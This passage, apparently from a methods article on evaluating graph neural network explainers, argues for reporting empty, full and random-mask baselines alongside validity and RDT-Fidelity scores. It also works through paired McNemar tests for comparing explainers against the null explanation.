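| GNNExplainer | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.19 | 0.10 | −0.17 |
| PGExplainer | 0.16 | 0.07 | −0.22 |
| Zorro, τ = 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

With a null score of 0.10, all five explainers improve on the null, and Grad does better than two methods designed for graphs. With a null score of 0.31, Grad barely improves on it, and those two graph methods do worse than selecting nothing. The conclusions about GNNExplainer and Zorro hardly change.

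The missing null row also affects how Funke and colleagues interpret their results. They suggest that PGM-Explainer and PGExplainer score badly because they select only a few nodes when the prediction depends on many. But a selection that is only too small should score close to the null. If the null score is 0.31, scores of 0.19 and 0.16 would mean that the selected nodes push the model towards wrong classes, which is a different fault from selecting too few nodes.

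With GIN, GNNExplainer may tie with the empty explanation. Its RDT-Fidelity is 0.26, the same as GradInput's, and on the citation networks GradInput's RDT-Fidelity always equalled the null score to two decimals. If GradInput also matches the null score here, then GNNExplainer, a graph-specific explainer, has the same result that Funke and colleagues criticized in gradient methods.

All of this is inference from related results. Measuring the null validity would settle most of it with very little compute, because running each model once with every feature set to zero gives the default class of every node. Measuring RDT-Fidelity would take 100 runs, one for each random filling.

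### What reporting frameworks ask for

Recent frameworks cover the reporting of choices that affect a null score, but not the score itself. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) propose a ten-item checklist for papers that use feature attributions. It covers the replacement value, any thresholding or normalisation of the scores, the random seeds, at least one check against a randomised model or randomised data, and at least one metric each for faithfulness and stability. No item covers the score of an empty, full or random mask. Sarpong and Commey describe the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

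One of Sarpong and Commey's examples of a compliant report describes Integrated Gradients on an image classifier, with a blurred image as the starting point and an insertion score of 0.74. A reader can't tell whether 0.74 is good, because the blurred image may already get a high score, and adding pixels in random order might give 0.70. Their diagram of the test already includes a comparison against a random ordering, so requiring that comparison in reports would be a small addition. The empty score would be even easier to add, since anyone who follows the checklist has already chosen and described the filler.

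Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, offer a framework for medical devices. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates such devices. They propose four criteria, in this order:

1. Consistency: similar inputs get similar explanations.
2. Plausibility: the explanation agrees with what experts would mark.
3. Fidelity: the explanation reflects how the model works, which evaluators can check by randomising the model's weights or deleting features.
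4. Usefulness: the explanation helps clinicians with their task.

An explainer has to pass the first three tests before an evaluator uses clinicians' time on the fourth. A blank heatmap would pass the first test perfectly because it never changes, but it would fail the second on any image that contains a lesion.

The framework doesn't require a null row for the first three criteria, but its test of usefulness nearly includes one. Lago and colleagues suggest that users perform the task with and without the explanation, and the condition without it is in effect an empty explanation. The same comparison would be useful earlier in the process.

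They leave pass marks to each application. An evaluator who sets one should set it on the rescaled score, because a required validity of 0.60 would mean a rescaled score of 0.55 for GIN on Cora but only 0.20 on PubMed.

### A reporting protocol

The table gives a fuller protocol. Some parts have published precedents, while the last two are recommendations that follow from the definition of validity.

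| What to report | Precedent |
|---|---|
| An empty row for every metric, model and dataset | Funke and colleagues, except on Amazon |
| A full row for the same | The denominator in Marks and colleagues |
| A random row matched to each explainer's size | Agarwal and colleagues, at one shared size |
| The replacement rule and mask conversion, the same for all explainers | Sarpong and Commey ask authors to state them |
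| Rescaled scores beside the raw ones | Carton and colleagues |
| Results by predicted class | Carton and colleagues give results by class |
| Validity where the empty explanation fails | None |
| Paired counts against each null | None |

Agarwal and colleagues kept the top 25% of every mask, so they needed only one random-baseline row per table. When explainers choose their own mask sizes, each needs a separate random baseline. For a hard mask, the evaluator can randomly draw as many nodes and features as the explainer selected for that case. For a soft mask, the evaluator can shuffle the explainer's own weights, which preserves both the mask's size and the scale of its weights.

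Matching sizes also requires a common unit. The circuit benchmark counts a component as equivalent to all of its outgoing connections, so that circuits made of different parts can be compared. On a citation network, the natural unit is an entry in the feature matrix. PGM-Explainer's masks for the GCN on Cora have an entropy equivalent to about 8 nodes. PGM-Explainer keeps all 1,433 features of each node, so its masks are equivalent to about 11,000 entries, compared with about 70 for Zorro at its stricter threshold.

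The outputs of all explainers and the random masks should go through the same conversion from soft to hard masks, but the empty and full masks should skip it. If code that keeps the top 30% of entries receives a mask of zeros, every entry ties, and the code may keep the first 30% in the list. The "empty" explanation would then contain hundreds of features. A full mask would lose 70% of its entries.

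The full row is worth running as a check on the evaluation code. Its validity score is 1 by definition, so a lower score means that something other than the mask is changing the predictions.

Reporting results by predicted class shows whether the average hides two different kinds of behaviour. Suppose the empty explanation is valid for 150 of 300 nodes, all in the default class, and two explainers each have a validity of 0.71.

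| | Valid in the default class | Valid in other classes | Validity | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First explainer | 150 of 150 | 63 of 150 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Second explainer | 90 of 150 | 123 of 150 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

The second explainer recovers the predictions for almost twice as many of the nodes that need evidence, but it also loses 60 predictions that filler alone would have preserved. Neither the raw nor the rescaled average shows this difference.

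### Paired counts

An explainer and the empty explanation are tested on the same nodes, so the evaluator should compare them node by node. Each node falls into one of four groups: both explanations are valid, only the explainer's is (b nodes), only the empty one is (c nodes), or neither is (n nodes). The rescaled validity is (b − c)/(b + n), and the explainer's validity on the nodes where the empty explanation is invalid is b/(b + n).

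McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the nodes on which the two disagree:

z = (b − c)/√(b + c).

If neither has a real advantage, z should lie between about −2 and 2 in 95% of samples.

For the GCN on Cora, Grad has a validity of 0.26 and the empty explanation has 0.22. On 300 nodes, that is 78 valid explanations against 66, so the nodes where only Grad is valid outnumber those where only the empty explanation is valid by 12. Funke and colleagues don't report how many nodes have valid explanations from both, and the result of the paired test depends on that number.

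| Both valid | Only Grad (b) | Only empty (c) | Neither (n) | Grad's validity where empty fails | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 12 | 0 | 222 | 0.05 | 3.5 |
| 54 | 24 | 12 | 210 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| 33 | 45 | 33 | 189 | 0.19 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 78 | 66 | 156 | 0.33 | 1.0 |

In the first row, Grad's advantage is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. In the last row, Grad gets a third of the difficult nodes right but all of the easy ones wrong, and its net gain could easily be due to chance. A test that treated the two scores as independent samples would give a z of about 1.15 in every row.

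The true value of c is probably near the top of the table. If Grad's soft masks let through very little of the input, the model should rarely predict anything other than its default class, so c should be small. The published averages can't confirm this, but rerunning the experiment with the released models could.

In some cases the overlap doesn't change the conclusion. On CiteSeer with the GCN, Grad's 84 valid explanations against 54 give a z of at least 2.5. On Cora with GIN, GradInput's 36 against 33 give a z of at most 1.7. Readers don't have to work out these bounds when a paper reports b and c.

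For RDT-Fidelity, the evaluator can take the difference between the scores of the explainer's explanation and the empty explanation for each node, then report the average difference and its standard error. Using the same random fillings for both explanations, as the released script does, removes some of the noise. The same method works for random masks if the evaluator first averages the scores of several masks per node.

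An isolated success in a large table may be due to chance. Comparing six explainers with the null in twelve settings takes 72 tests, and three or four would pass a 5% threshold even if no explainer were better than the null. Nodes in the same network can also share neighbours, so 300 nodes may provide less independent evidence than the formula assumes.

A paired test also applies only to the trained model it was run on. Retraining can change the default class, and with it the null score, so a general claim about an explainer requires testing several trained models and reporting null rows for each.
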